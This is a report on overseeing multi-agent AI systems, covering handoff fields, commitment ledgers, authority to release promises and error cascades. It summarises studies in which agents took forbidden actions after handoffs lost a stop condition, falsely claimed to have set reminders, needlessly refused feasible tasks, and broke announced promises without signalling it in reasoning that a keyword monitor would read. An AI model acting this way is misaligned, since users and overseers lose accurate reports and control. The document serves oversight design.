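| All except responsible authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| No repair, but the executor must check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The stop status had the largest effect on what the executor did next. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. Telling an agent that approval is missing does little unless the handoff also includes an instruction to wait. The other fields are still worth keeping, because an agent that stops without knowing who can help may stay stuck.

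The repair was easier than it would be in a real system because the researchers knew the correct blocker and could copy it in. In practice, someone first has to find the original condition, which is why M2 needs a pointer to M1. When the researchers restored the fallback, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so some executors may have just followed the new recommendation.

The last row of the table matters most to an overseer. A simple instruction to check authorisation almost eliminated forbidden actions, and stricter versions eliminated them. But the checks didn't repair the handoffs, 95.3% of which were still damaged. A company should use such checks, but it shouldn't take good behaviour as evidence that its handoffs are sound. If another agent later reuses the same text without being told to check, the condition will still be missing.

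### What a length limit removes first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured what models drop when they have to be brief. They wrote 36 scenarios in which a conversation contains facts that the next agent needs and limits on how it may use information, such as "for the coordinator only" and "not confirmed". A judge model scored each item from 0 (absent from the handoff) to 1 (preserved).

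| Model | Limits, ordinary handoffs | Limits, at most 25 words | Facts, at most 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With the 25-word cap, the models left out 25% to 39% of the limits altogether, but none of the facts. They dropped these limits even though the original conversations averaged only 29 words.

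Some kinds of limit held up better than others under the cap. Outright bans on disclosure scored 0.865 with GPT-5-mini and 0.675 with DeepSeek-R1. Expressions of doubt such as "not confirmed" scored 0.482 and 0.375, and notes that somebody had shared a fact privately scored 0.285 and 0.075. The word "unconfirmed" in M1 is an expression of doubt, which short summaries often lose.

The wording of a limit also affected whether the next agent obeyed it. With GPT-5-mini, the protected information leaked in 35 of 48 tests when the limit was worded as "use discretion". A polite request not to disclose the information reduced the leaks to 6, and a plain statement that it was confidential reduced them to 2. These tests concerned privacy, so the numbers don't transfer directly to stock limits, but they are consistent with the finding that a stop status works better than a mention of a missing approval.

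A schema gave mixed results. Without the hard cap, DeepSeek-R1 preserved more limits with a schema than with free text (0.834 against 0.781), but GPT-5-mini (0.938 against 0.976) and Qwen3 (0.847 against 0.939) preserved fewer. The results depended heavily on whether the fields were correct. When the researchers themselves listed the permitted audiences for every fact, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 leaked nothing in 48 tests each, and Qwen3 leaked in 4. When they reversed the meaning of those lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 tests and DeepSeek-R1 in 38.

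Wang and colleagues wrote the correct lists by hand from the known answers, so the result shows what is possible when the schema is filled in correctly. Getting a model to fill one in reliably remains the harder problem. An overseer could start by checking a sample of completed fields against the source messages.

### When the sender has not worked it out yet

The stock agent had the recount condition but did not pass it on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examines a different problem, where the sender is still trying to understand the task.

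Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent is given two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps indicate the correct dial settings and that one button starts a countdown. Each attempt, called a life, ends with a score from 0 to 5. The starting situation changes from life to life but the rules stay the same, so a useful note has to explain a rule. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters, and each of the six models averaged at least 4.6 when given the rules.

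The experiment compared two ways of learning. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Each writer had seen only the previous note and its own life.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The eighth agent in the chain did about as well, on average, as a single agent after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model. The chain lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience.

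To find the source of the loss, Liu added two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, each agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. The loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol's loss was largest, the single agent scored 4.24 on average and the ordinary chain scored 1.65. The chain that passed on full records scored 4.29, and the chain whose note-writers could read those records scored 3.47.

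| Source of the loss | Calculation | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change of agent | 4.24 − 4.29 | −0.05 |
| Compressing the record once | 4.29 − 3.47 | 0.82 |
| Writing each note from the previous note | 3.47 − 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Total | 4.24 − 1.65 | 2.59 |

Changing the agent made no meaningful difference. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol was hardest hit, writing notes from the full record regained 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, or 70%. gpt-6-astra, the strongest model in the study, regained 82% on its own ten hardest-hit worlds. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra regained only 40%. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol regained 0.39 of 0.64 marks, or about 61%, so the 70% figure shouldn't be read as typical.

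Asking for a more orderly note didn't help. On its ten worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.57 when the writer had to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.65 with the plain request. With the limit doubled to 600 characters, it scored 1.95 with the ledger and 2.48 without it.

The two experiments concern different problems, so this result doesn't contradict the benefit of restoring four fields to a blocker. In the blocker tasks, the reviewer already knew the condition, and the fields provided a fixed place to state it. In the hidden-rule worlds, a rule might become visible only after several lives. The writer had nothing correct to enter under "confirmed", and earlier writers had discarded the observations that would have revealed the rule. The chain lost only 0.03 marks in worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives, but 1.01 in worlds where it needed more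 than four lives or never succeeded.

Both problems could occur at the wholesaler. The stock agent had read the missing recount condition, so a schema could have preserved it. But suppose the warehouse scanner occasionally adds a zero. Each week's stock agent notices one strange count and notes that somebody has corrected it. Nobody sees that the error is always tenfold unless they compare several original reports. Adding a field for open questions wouldn't help much, because no single agent has enough information to ask the right question.

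Notes can also preserve mistakes and so spread false information, which a later section covers. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. Writing each new summary from the original record is therefore safer than repeatedly updating the last summary. Liu tested small artificial worlds and does not claim to show how much would be lost in real work, but avoiding that loss is worth the modest effort of storing the originals.

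### How much of the record the receiver should read

The full record can be kept without requiring every agent to read all of it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) used a set of 500 programming tasks and switched coding agents from one model to another partway through a task. The first model's file edits always stayed in place. The new model received the first model's full history, a summary of it, or no history.

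The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each method closed. A value of 0% means the result was no better than using the weaker model throughout, and 100% means it matched the stronger model. The outgoing model wrote the summaries used here.

| Switch | Full history | Summary | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 36% | 40% | 84% |
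| Claude, stronger to weaker | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 79% | 72% | 53% |

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's history, while a weaker model benefited from the stronger model's. For the Claude pair, passing everything to the stronger model also cost more, at an average of $1.61 per task, compared with $0.90 for abandoning the first attempt at the same point and letting the stronger model start again.

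This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a new agent can use a complete record as well as the agent that produced it. In that experiment, the agents used the same model, and the record contained only screens and actions. The coding histories also included the first model's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that observations are useful to any successor, while a weaker model's reasoning can mislead a stronger one. Ganz and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately, and they ran each task only once in each configuration.

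Dropping the history was also less dangerous in their setting than it would be at the wholesaler, because the new model still had the original task and the edited files. The planning agent would have no other source for the recount condition. When work has a blocker, it makes sense to state the blocker in the handoff and include a pointer to the original evidence, so the receiver learns about the blocker without having to read every abandoned idea.

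### What hospitals learned about handovers

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand patients over at the end of a shift. I-PASS, a method for these handovers, takes its name from its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The next doctor uses the contingency plans if the patient's condition changes, much as an agent uses a fallback while a blocker remains.

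*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 patient admissions at nine hospitals before and after junior doctors in children's medicine began using I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme over the same period. The programme also included training and feedback, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from I-PASS's five-part format.

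The last part of I-PASS is a form of read-back, in which the receiver restates the important points and asks questions. Sun and colleagues' executors failed to recognise the blocker in most runs with damaged handoffs, which suggests that someone who knew about the blocker would often notice the problem from a restatement. But none of the four experiments on agents tested read-back, so it remains a reasonable guess that it would help between agents.

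The check has to compare the restatement with the message that set the limit. Suppose the planning agent replies, "1,400 units are available, and I may offer 1,000." If the stock agent compares this with M2, it will find no error, because M2 contained no limit. Comparing it with M1 would reveal the missing condition. The harness could send the restatement to the source of the limit, or have a separate model compare it with M1. Since this adds a message and some delay, the wholesaler might reserve it for handoffs that can lead to a promise or a payment.

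### A bad and a good version of M2

The original M2 contained a number and nothing else. A version with fixed fields could look like this.

| Field | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Missing | Decide how many units to include in this week's offers |
| State of the work | "1,400 available" | Warehouse report received; recount not done |
| Evidence | Missing | M1 lists 1,400 units, unconfirmed |
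| Open question | Missing | How many units are really there? |
| Stop status | Missing | Do not commit more than 500 units |
| Prerequisite | Missing | Warehouse recount |
| Responsible authority | Missing | Warehouse manager |
| Fallback | Missing | Request a recount; offer no more than 500 units meanwhile |
| Receiver's authority | Missing | May plan offers within the stop; may not lift it |
| Open commitments | Missing | None recorded for this stock |
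| Full record | Missing | Link to M1 |

The bad version drops the recount condition and presents an unchecked figure as fact. An offer of 1,000 units then even looks cautious, because it would seem to leave 400 in reserve.

A middle version, such as "1,400 available, recount pending", would look more careful but wouldn't be much safer. Without an instruction to wait for the recount, the planning agent could reasonably assume it is routine and offer 1,000 units in the meantime.

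M1 doesn't include the name of the person who can lift the limit. In the good version, the stock agent has taken the warehouse manager's name from the company's rules. If the rules didn't identify that person, the stock agent should write "unknown" and leave the stop in place, because a guess could give the wrong person power over it.

The good version can fit all four fields of the blocker and the disputed figure into just 18 words: "Stop above 500 units until recount; warehouse manager decides; meanwhile offer 500 or fewer. Report lists 1,400, unconfirmed."

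Even this message would not fully protect the customer. It repeats the warehouse's limit of 500 units exactly, but only 140 are on the shelves. The planning agent could stay within the limit and still offer 360 units that don't exist, and only the recount would reveal the mistake.

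## Keeping track of promises and deciding who may cancel them

The handoff form has a field for open commitments, but an agent can fill it in only if something has kept track of those commitments. Once the sales agent sends M4, the wholesaler owes a customer 1,000 units by Friday. Before then, the wholesaler may deliver, run out of stock or find another supplier, and the customer may decide it no longer wants the goods. None of this changes the text of M4, so the overseer needs a commitment ledger, a separate record of every open promise and its current status.

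### The parts of a commitment and its life cycle

Computer scientists worked out a formal account of promises between programs long before language models could make any. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, identified the main operations on a commitment, and Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti later defined messages by their effects on commitments. Tang and colleagues build on both in a definition with six parts:

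c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Once condition φ holds, debtor x must perform action α for creditor y within time window δ, unless release ρ ends the obligation. In M4, the debtor is the wholesaler, acting through its sales agent, and the creditor is the customer. The action is delivering 1,000 units, and the window closes on Friday.

M4 has no condition, so the wholesaler owes the delivery as soon as it sends the promise. "We will deliver 1,000 units by Friday if a recount confirms them" would have been safer. Only 140 units were on the shelves, so the condition would have failed and the wholesaler would have owed nothing. A condition can also refer to another promise. *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024) describes agents that accept a commitment only when another agent makes one in return, as when a customer promises to pay if the wholesaler promises to deliver.

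| Stage or event | What it means | Example with M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor makes the promise | The sales agent sends M4 |
| Active | The promise is open | The wholesaler owes 1,000 units |
| Fulfilled | The debtor does what it promised | 1,000 units arrive by Friday |
| Violated | The deadline passes and the debtor has not done it | Only 140 units arrive |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws the promise | The wholesaler writes that it cannot deliver |
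| Released | Someone with standing frees the debtor | The customer writes that it no longer needs the goods |
| Delegated | A new debtor takes over | Another supplier agrees to deliver |
| Assigned | A new creditor takes over | The customer passes its order to a sister company |

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* divides the active stage into conditional commitments, whose condition doesn't yet hold, and detached ones, whose condition has been met. If the debtor cancels a conditional commitment, it ends, but cancelling a detached one is a violation. A commitment can also expire because its condition fails, or be suspended temporarily.

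The overseer needs to distinguish cancelling a promise from releasing the debtor from it. The wholesaler's managing director can order the sales agent not to deliver, and the agent may have to obey, but the ledger should then list M4 as cancelled by the debtor. Only the customer, or someone acting with the customer's authority, can release the wholesaler. If the ledger listed both events as "closed", the overseer could not tell from it that a promise had been broken.

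Commitments also let an overseer follow an exchange that departs from the expected order. Pınar Yolum and Singh used them to design protocols that, according to *G2CP* (2026), let agents act flexibly and handle exceptions. For example, a customer might pay before the goods arrive or a week after. A fixed script would need a branch for each case, but the ledger only has to show what each side still owes.

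### Why an observer can check promises but not beliefs

The older agent language KQML and its successor FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, instead define the meaning of a message by what the sender and receiver believe and intend. For example, a 1994 definition of KQML set conditions for each type of message on the mental states of both agents before and after sending.

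Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that communication is public while beliefs are private. An observer can't verify an agent's beliefs without seeing inside it. Even knowing exactly how the agent is built doesn't settle which beliefs it has, because more than one set may fit the same program. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) agrees that nobody can determine whether an arbitrary program complies with either language, but makes an exception for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language that represents beliefs explicitly. That exception doesn't cover language models such as the stock agent, which has no list of beliefs the overseer could check to see whether it "believed" the figure of 1,400.

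Singh starts instead from conventions. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by the gesture. By the same reasoning, sending M4 is enough to create an entry in the ledger. (Whether M4 also binds the wholesaler in law is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

In Singh's account, an agent makes three public claims with every message. This table shows the claims made when x promises y that p will happen. C stands for a commitment, F for "eventually", R for the actual course of events, I for "intends" and G for the group in which the agents communicate.

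| Claim | Formula | Meaning | When the overseer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | C(x, y, RFp) | p will happen | At the deadline |
| Subjective | C(x, y, xIFp) | x intends p to happen | Not directly |
| Practical | C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇝ RFp) | If x promises p, x can make it happen | Before the promise goes out |

The overseer works mostly on the practical claim, because checking it before sending can prevent the damage. The objective claim is easier to settle, but the overseer has to wait until Friday to do so. The overseer can check both claims without knowing anything about the agent's intentions.

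Public messages don't guarantee that both sides agree on what one owes the other. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, point out that agents communicate with delays and so observe events in different orders. Suppose the sales agent had only made an offer, which it could withdraw until the customer accepted, and it withdrew the offer while the customer's acceptance was on its way. The wholesaler's log would show the withdrawal first, while the customer's log would show the acceptance first. Chopra and Singh propose a combination of precise definitions, message patterns and mild constraints on behaviour that keeps the two sides aligned. A simple measure in the same spirit is to leave a withdrawal marked "sent" until the customer's agent acknowledges it.

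### Entering M4 in the ledger

Agents that write in ordinary prose don't label their promises, so a program has to find them. Tang and colleagues' detector is a language model that reads the agent's whole turn, including its tool calls. For each promise of later action, it extracts the wording, who is to act, the trigger, the time and the abilities the action requires. It skips sentences that look like promises but aren't, such as "I can set reminders" or an email the agent drafts for a user to send.

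When the detector found a promise in a response, human annotators agreed in 94% of cases, but it found one in only 69% of the responses where the annotators did. A ledger that relied on this detector alone would leave out many promises.

For important promises, it is better to make the agent create the ledger entry before any message goes out. The wholesaler could require the sales agent to make offers through a tool with fields for the customer, quantity and deadline. The harness would then write the entry and generate the message from it. A detector could still scan the agent's other messages for promises made outside the tool.

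| Field | Entry for M4 |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The wholesaler, through the sales agent |
| Creditor | The customer, through its own agent |
| Condition | None |
| Action | Deliver 1,000 units |
| Deadline | Friday; M4 gives no hour |
| Who may release it | The customer, or a person the customer names |
| Status | Active since 09:00:35 |
| Evidence for the status | M4 as sent |
| Basis | M3, which rests on M2 and M1 |
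| Open blocker | No more than 500 units before a recount (M1) |
| Action taken to secure it | None; no stock reserved |

The entry contains both the quantity in M4 and the limit in M1, which no single agent's log did. A program can compare 1,000 with 500 and raise an alarm without interpreting any of the messages. But it has to trace the sources back to M1 to find the limit, so the ledger depends on the provenance fields in the message records.

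The ledger also lets the program add up promises. If the sales agent offers 400 units to each of three customers, every offer is within a limit of 500, but together they commit the wholesaler to 1,200. The agent might handle each customer in a separate context and never see the total.

The evidence field guards against an agent marking a promise as fulfilled too early. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) record the work that agents owe to a shared task. An item is "closed" when an agent has finished it, but "accepted" only after a check has validated the result. Each change of status must link to an observable action and valid evidence. For M4, the status should change to "fulfilled" when the customer confirms receipt of 1,000 units, not when the transport agent reports that the trucks have left.

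It makes more sense to keep claims such as M2, the stock agent's "1,400 available", in the message record and link to them from the ledger, because a claim has no deadline and nobody fulfils it. Some authors would enter M2 in the ledger as well. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* distinguishes a commitment to the truth of a claim, such as M2, from a commitment to bring something about.

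### Checking a promise before it goes out

Tang and colleagues check for empty promises in two steps. First, a program checks whether the agent's tools and runtime would let it carry out the action when the condition holds and before the deadline.

The next step is to check whether the agent has done anything to ensure it keeps the promise. Suppose an assistant has a scheduler and writes "I'll remind you at 9 am". The promise is feasible, but nothing will happen at nine unless the assistant creates the reminder. The researchers describe a promise as anchored if the agent makes the call that enables it in the same turn.

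They tested this on the 293 requests described earlier, in five set-ups. One gave the model no tools and another gave it basic ones, such as a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to pass tasks to human staff. They ran each set-up with and without a short description of what the agent could do between messages, and with the model acting as either a general assistant or a customer-service agent. The four open-weight models produced 23,440 responses in total.

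The general assistant without tools or a description had a failure rate of 45.9%, made up of 37.2% empty promises and 8.7% false claims to have already acted. The frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do.

The 45.9% figure may be too high, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators read as honest refusals or questions. The most cautious correction for this gives a rate of at least 31.5%. The failure rate also varied with the source of the requests. Across both roles, the models failed on 51.7% of requests the researchers wrote from templates, 26.2% of those from voice-assistant data and 12.0% of those from customer-support data. A company with real customer requests might therefore see fewer failures, though 12% would still be a lot of false reassurance.

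With a scheduler, the open-weight models' failure rate was 14.8%. They still made no tool call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details.

The researchers then tried three fixes. The table shows the change in percentage points for the four open-weight models. In a needless refusal, the agent declines a request it could have carried out.

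| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what the agent can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Describing the runtime adds almost no overhead and helps when the agent has no tools, but it made no difference when the agent had a scheduler. Firm instructions made the models decline reminders that they could have set. Checking and rewriting each reply worked best overall, but it requires an extra pass every time, and it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points when the agent had the memory tool.

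None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler reliably. The rewriting step, for example, removed the unsupported promise from the text but didn't change the tool calls. The user then knows that no reminder exists, which is better than believing one does, but still won't be reminded. A company could instead hold back the reply until the agent has made the call that schedules the reminder. That would probably serve users better, but it has not been tested.

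For M4, the enabling call would be a stock reservation. Tang and colleagues' checker looks only for a suitable call and doesn't compare its details with the promise, so it would accept a reservation of 100 units as support for a promise of 1,000. The wholesaler's check should compare the quantities. It should also read the blocker, because a stock system that lists 1,400 units will reserve 1,000 of them unless someone has also entered the limit of 500 there.

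### Who may release a promise

Once an agent has made a promise, the messages that need the most care are those that try to cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study an office chat assistant that promises Alice it will book a room once her agenda is final. A colleague later writes "don't book it". Wei and colleagues argue that rank is the wrong test here, though many systems would obey whoever is more senior, because the colleague is trying to give up something that belongs to Alice.

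They define the set of people with standing over a commitment c as

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

where y is the creditor and π is the policy of the organisation that runs the assistant. A junior colleague whom Alice has asked to decide is therefore in the set, while her manager is outside it unless the policy says otherwise. The same person can have standing over one promise and none over the next.

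An agent can make two opposite errors. It can drop a promise on the word of someone without the authority to cancel it, which the researchers call unauthorised release, or carry out a promise that the creditor has already released, which they call override. A test has to measure both, because an agent can avoid unauthorised release completely by never dropping a promise, or avoid override by dropping promises whenever asked.

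The experiment had fifteen situations, which varied who spoke and how. In some, the creditor or a named delegate cancelled the promise, and in others a colleague, manager or bot did. Others involved hints, second-hand reports, claims that the action had become impossible, or attempts by a colleague to revive a promise that the creditor had cancelled. The researchers combined these situations with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, giving 1,440 episodes. They used a quarter of the episodes to tune the prompts and the judge and reported results for the other 1,080.

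One policy didn't mention cancellations. The other allowed only the requester or someone they named to cancel, and required the agent to check any other cancellation with the requester. Each cell below gives the rate without this explicit policy, then with it.

| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise without asking, on the word of someone without standing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% |
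| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation but did the job anyway when the condition came true a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of the conversation but deferred to whoever had spoken. Without the policy, they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. The policy largely corrected this in both models. It had little effect on override in the smaller models, and it made override more common in gpt-6-luna.

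Some of the promises that models seemed to drop in response to a cancellation would have been dropped anyway. Llama dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its 61% in the last column is almost no evidence about standing. Even gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17%, because one type of request left out the text to post and the model asked for it instead of posting.

When the creditor cancelled a promise and a colleague then wrote that the assistant should go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs without the policy. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, obeyed in 8%. An agent that places an order the customer has cancelled can be just as expensive as one that drops work, which is the failure companies tend to worry about.

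### What a ledger adds to a release policy

Wei and colleagues also tested which information corrects which error. Showing the models a list of open promises and their creditors reduced unauthorised release for most models but increased override for three. Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the list still showed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding a line that recorded the release reduced the rate to 32%.

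In those tests, the researchers supplied the correct list. They next gave five of the models tools to keep their own ledger and showed each model its ledger after every message. The override rate fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. But without a release policy, when a message came from someone without the authority to cancel a promise, the models recorded it as a release in 42% to 85% of cases and then acted on the mistaken entry.

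The combination of ledger and policy did best on strict accuracy, the share of episodes in which the agent did the right thing and, where necessary, told the creditor about it.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
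| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

The improvement over the policy alone is clear only for gpt-6-luna, since the uncertainty ranges overlap for the other four models. Even with both measures, Llama recorded 68% of the unauthorised messages as releases and Qwen3.5-9B recorded 46%.

These last figures suggest that the model shouldn't make the final decision to mark a promise as "released". The ledger already names the creditor, and the harness can identify the sender of each message, so a short program can block M4 from being marked as released unless the message comes from the customer or a recorded delegate. The model would still have to recognise that "we're sorted for this week, thanks" may be a cancellation, and ask the customer if it isn't sure. Wei and colleagues didn't test this division of labour.

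At the wholesaler, the planning agent might tell the sales agent on Wednesday to forget the 1,000 units because another customer will pay more. The planning agent may direct the sales agent's work, but it has no authority to cancel M4. The wholesaler couldn't fix this with a policy that lets its own managers release promises to customers, because the customer isn't part of the wholesaler and a release has to come from the customer's side. In the office chat, by contrast, the assistant, Alice and her manager all belonged to the organisation whose policy applied.

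### Promises that agents make to other agents

*Empty Commitments* and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* both studied promises that agents made to people, so applying their results to promises between agents is an inference. This seems reasonable for the feasibility check, because whether an agent has a scheduler doesn't depend on who receives its promise. It is less certain for releases, because an agent that receives a promise might cancel it more often than a person would, or pass on a cancellation from someone the agent that made it can't identify.

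There is some direct evidence on promises between agents, though from rather artificial settings. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, had pairs of agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft. One agent might promise to hand over planks, and the other to make a crafting table from them and put it in a chest. Using Singh's notation C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome), the researchers write the pair of promises as

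C(a, b, ⊤, H) and C(b, a, H, T)

The symbol ⊤ means that a's promise has no condition. H is the verified receipt of the planks, and T is the finished job. Agent b owes nothing until H is true. Software checked inventories and objects in the game to see whether each promise had been kept, which is much better evidence than an agent's own report.

Zhu and colleagues also judged separately whether the agents had completed the original task. In one test, they altered the feedback about which agent should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and kept all of them, and the product reached its destination. But none of the 480 trials counted as a success, because the wrong agent had done the crafting. An overseer who looked only at a ledger of kept promises would have seen no failures. Similarly, the wholesaler could keep M4 by buying 860 units from a competitor at a loss.

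Zhang and colleagues' work on shared tasks gives a reason to act on such records promptly. They compared a system that only observed the agents' work and obligations with one that also used this information to send problems back for repair. In runs with a real language model, the finished task scored 0.356 on average with observation alone and 0.667 with repairs. The model was tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and chose from a limited set of candidate actions. The agents were also fully cooperative and owed work to a common task, which is simpler than a promise between a buyer and a seller.

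Agents may be less reliable when they have something to gain. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six standard games from economics. In one game, players announce how many tokens they will put into a common fund that benefits everyone, then privately choose how many to contribute. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

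That figure doesn't mean that a sales agent would break more than half its promises to customers. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they hadn't chosen to make. Each scenario contained one model and a description of what the other players had announced, and the rules didn't penalise a change of mind. Some departures also left the group no worse off. In a game about a crowded bar, for instance, a player who stays away after announcing a visit may benefit everyone.

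It does show that an agent can break a feasible promise because it has a reason to do something else, which neither a tool check nor a stock reservation rules out. Most of the models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they had noticed they were breaking a promise, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would miss many of these cases. A ledger lets overseers compare the promise with the later action without relying on what the agent writes about itself.

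### Which promises should wait for a person

Software for agents can include checkpoints, where execution pauses until a person gives permission or supplies missing information. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes these checkpoints a basic component of an application, alongside agents, tools and data sources. Deciding where to put them is the difficult part. If every promise has to wait for approval, reviewers will soon approve promises without reading them, and the wholesaler will lose most of the speed it bought the agents for.

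None of the experiments above tested a rule for choosing which promises should wait for approval, so the choice has to rest on judgement about what could go wrong and how hard it would be to put right. An unresolved blocker should always stop a promise, and so should reliance on people or agents who haven't agreed to do their part. A large promise to an outside party should need approval even when everything appears to be in order, because the company can't withdraw it alone and undoing the actions that follow from it may be costly. The size limit should apply to the total of open promises, for the reason given earlier. Requiring approval also makes sense when the agent or its principal would profit from breaking the promise later.

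| Promise | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent to planning agent: a new count at noon, with the job already scheduled | Send | Internal, easy to withdraw and anchored |
| Sales agent to a regular customer: 50 units by Friday, with stock reserved | Send | Small, anchored and within the total limit |
| Sales agent to a customer: "A colleague will call you within the hour" | Wait | No colleague has accepted the task |
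| Sales agent to a customer: a discount on every order for a year | Wait | Long-lasting and hard to withdraw |
| M4: 1,000 units by Friday | Wait | Open blocker, large quantity and no stock reserved |

The request to approve M4 should show the ledger entry, with the words "unconfirmed" and "recount" quoted from M1. If it only asked "Offer 1,000 units to this customer?", almost anyone in sales would say yes. The approver also needs the right authority. A sales manager can agree to the price and the delivery date, but only the warehouse manager can lift the limit on stock. The harness should not treat a busy manager's silence as approval, and should leave the promise unsent if nobody answers in time.

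While the customer's agent waits for a reply, the sales agent could write, "We are checking our stock and will confirm a quantity by 3 pm." This message is far less risky than M4, but it is also a promise. It needs its own ledger entry and a task scheduled for 3 pm, or the wholesaler will forget it.

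## Finding where a false input spreads

Every agent that plans, sells or books transport for this product works from a figure ten times too high until someone at the wholesaler recounts the stock. An error cascade is the spread of one false statement through agents that build on it. An overseer who knows how cascades grow can put a few checks where they prevent the most damage.

### How one count turns into a cascade

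A cascade starts when an agent accepts a false statement without checking it. The stock agent reads "1,400" and has no second count to compare it with. It then repeats the figure in M2 without naming its source.

The planning agent combines the figure with other claims, such as a sales forecast, and concludes that an offer of 1,000 units is safe. The error is harder to see in M3, M4 and M5 because they don't contain the number 1,400. An overseer who searches the log for that number will find only M1 and M2.

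Finally, other agents appear to confirm the error. Suppose the sales agent asks the stock agent and the planning agent whether 1,000 units are realistic, and both say yes. Counting M3, the sales agent now has three messages that agree, but all three are based on the same warehouse report. This may not trigger an alert. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal.

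*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines adoption in a way that also covers the hidden steps. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. By this definition, M2 adopts the count by stating it, and M3, M4 and M5 adopt it by relying on it. Mentioning a claim only to reject it is not adoption.

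They also distinguish errors of factuality, which contradict the outside world, from errors of faithfulness, which contradict or go beyond the evidence the agent received. M2 contains both, because there aren't 1,400 units and M1 never presented the figure as settled. The faithfulness error is easier to catch, since a program can compare M2 with M1 without anyone visiting the warehouse.

### Other ways for agents to agree on something false

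Xie and colleagues call the end state of a cascade false consensus. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, the average across n agents is

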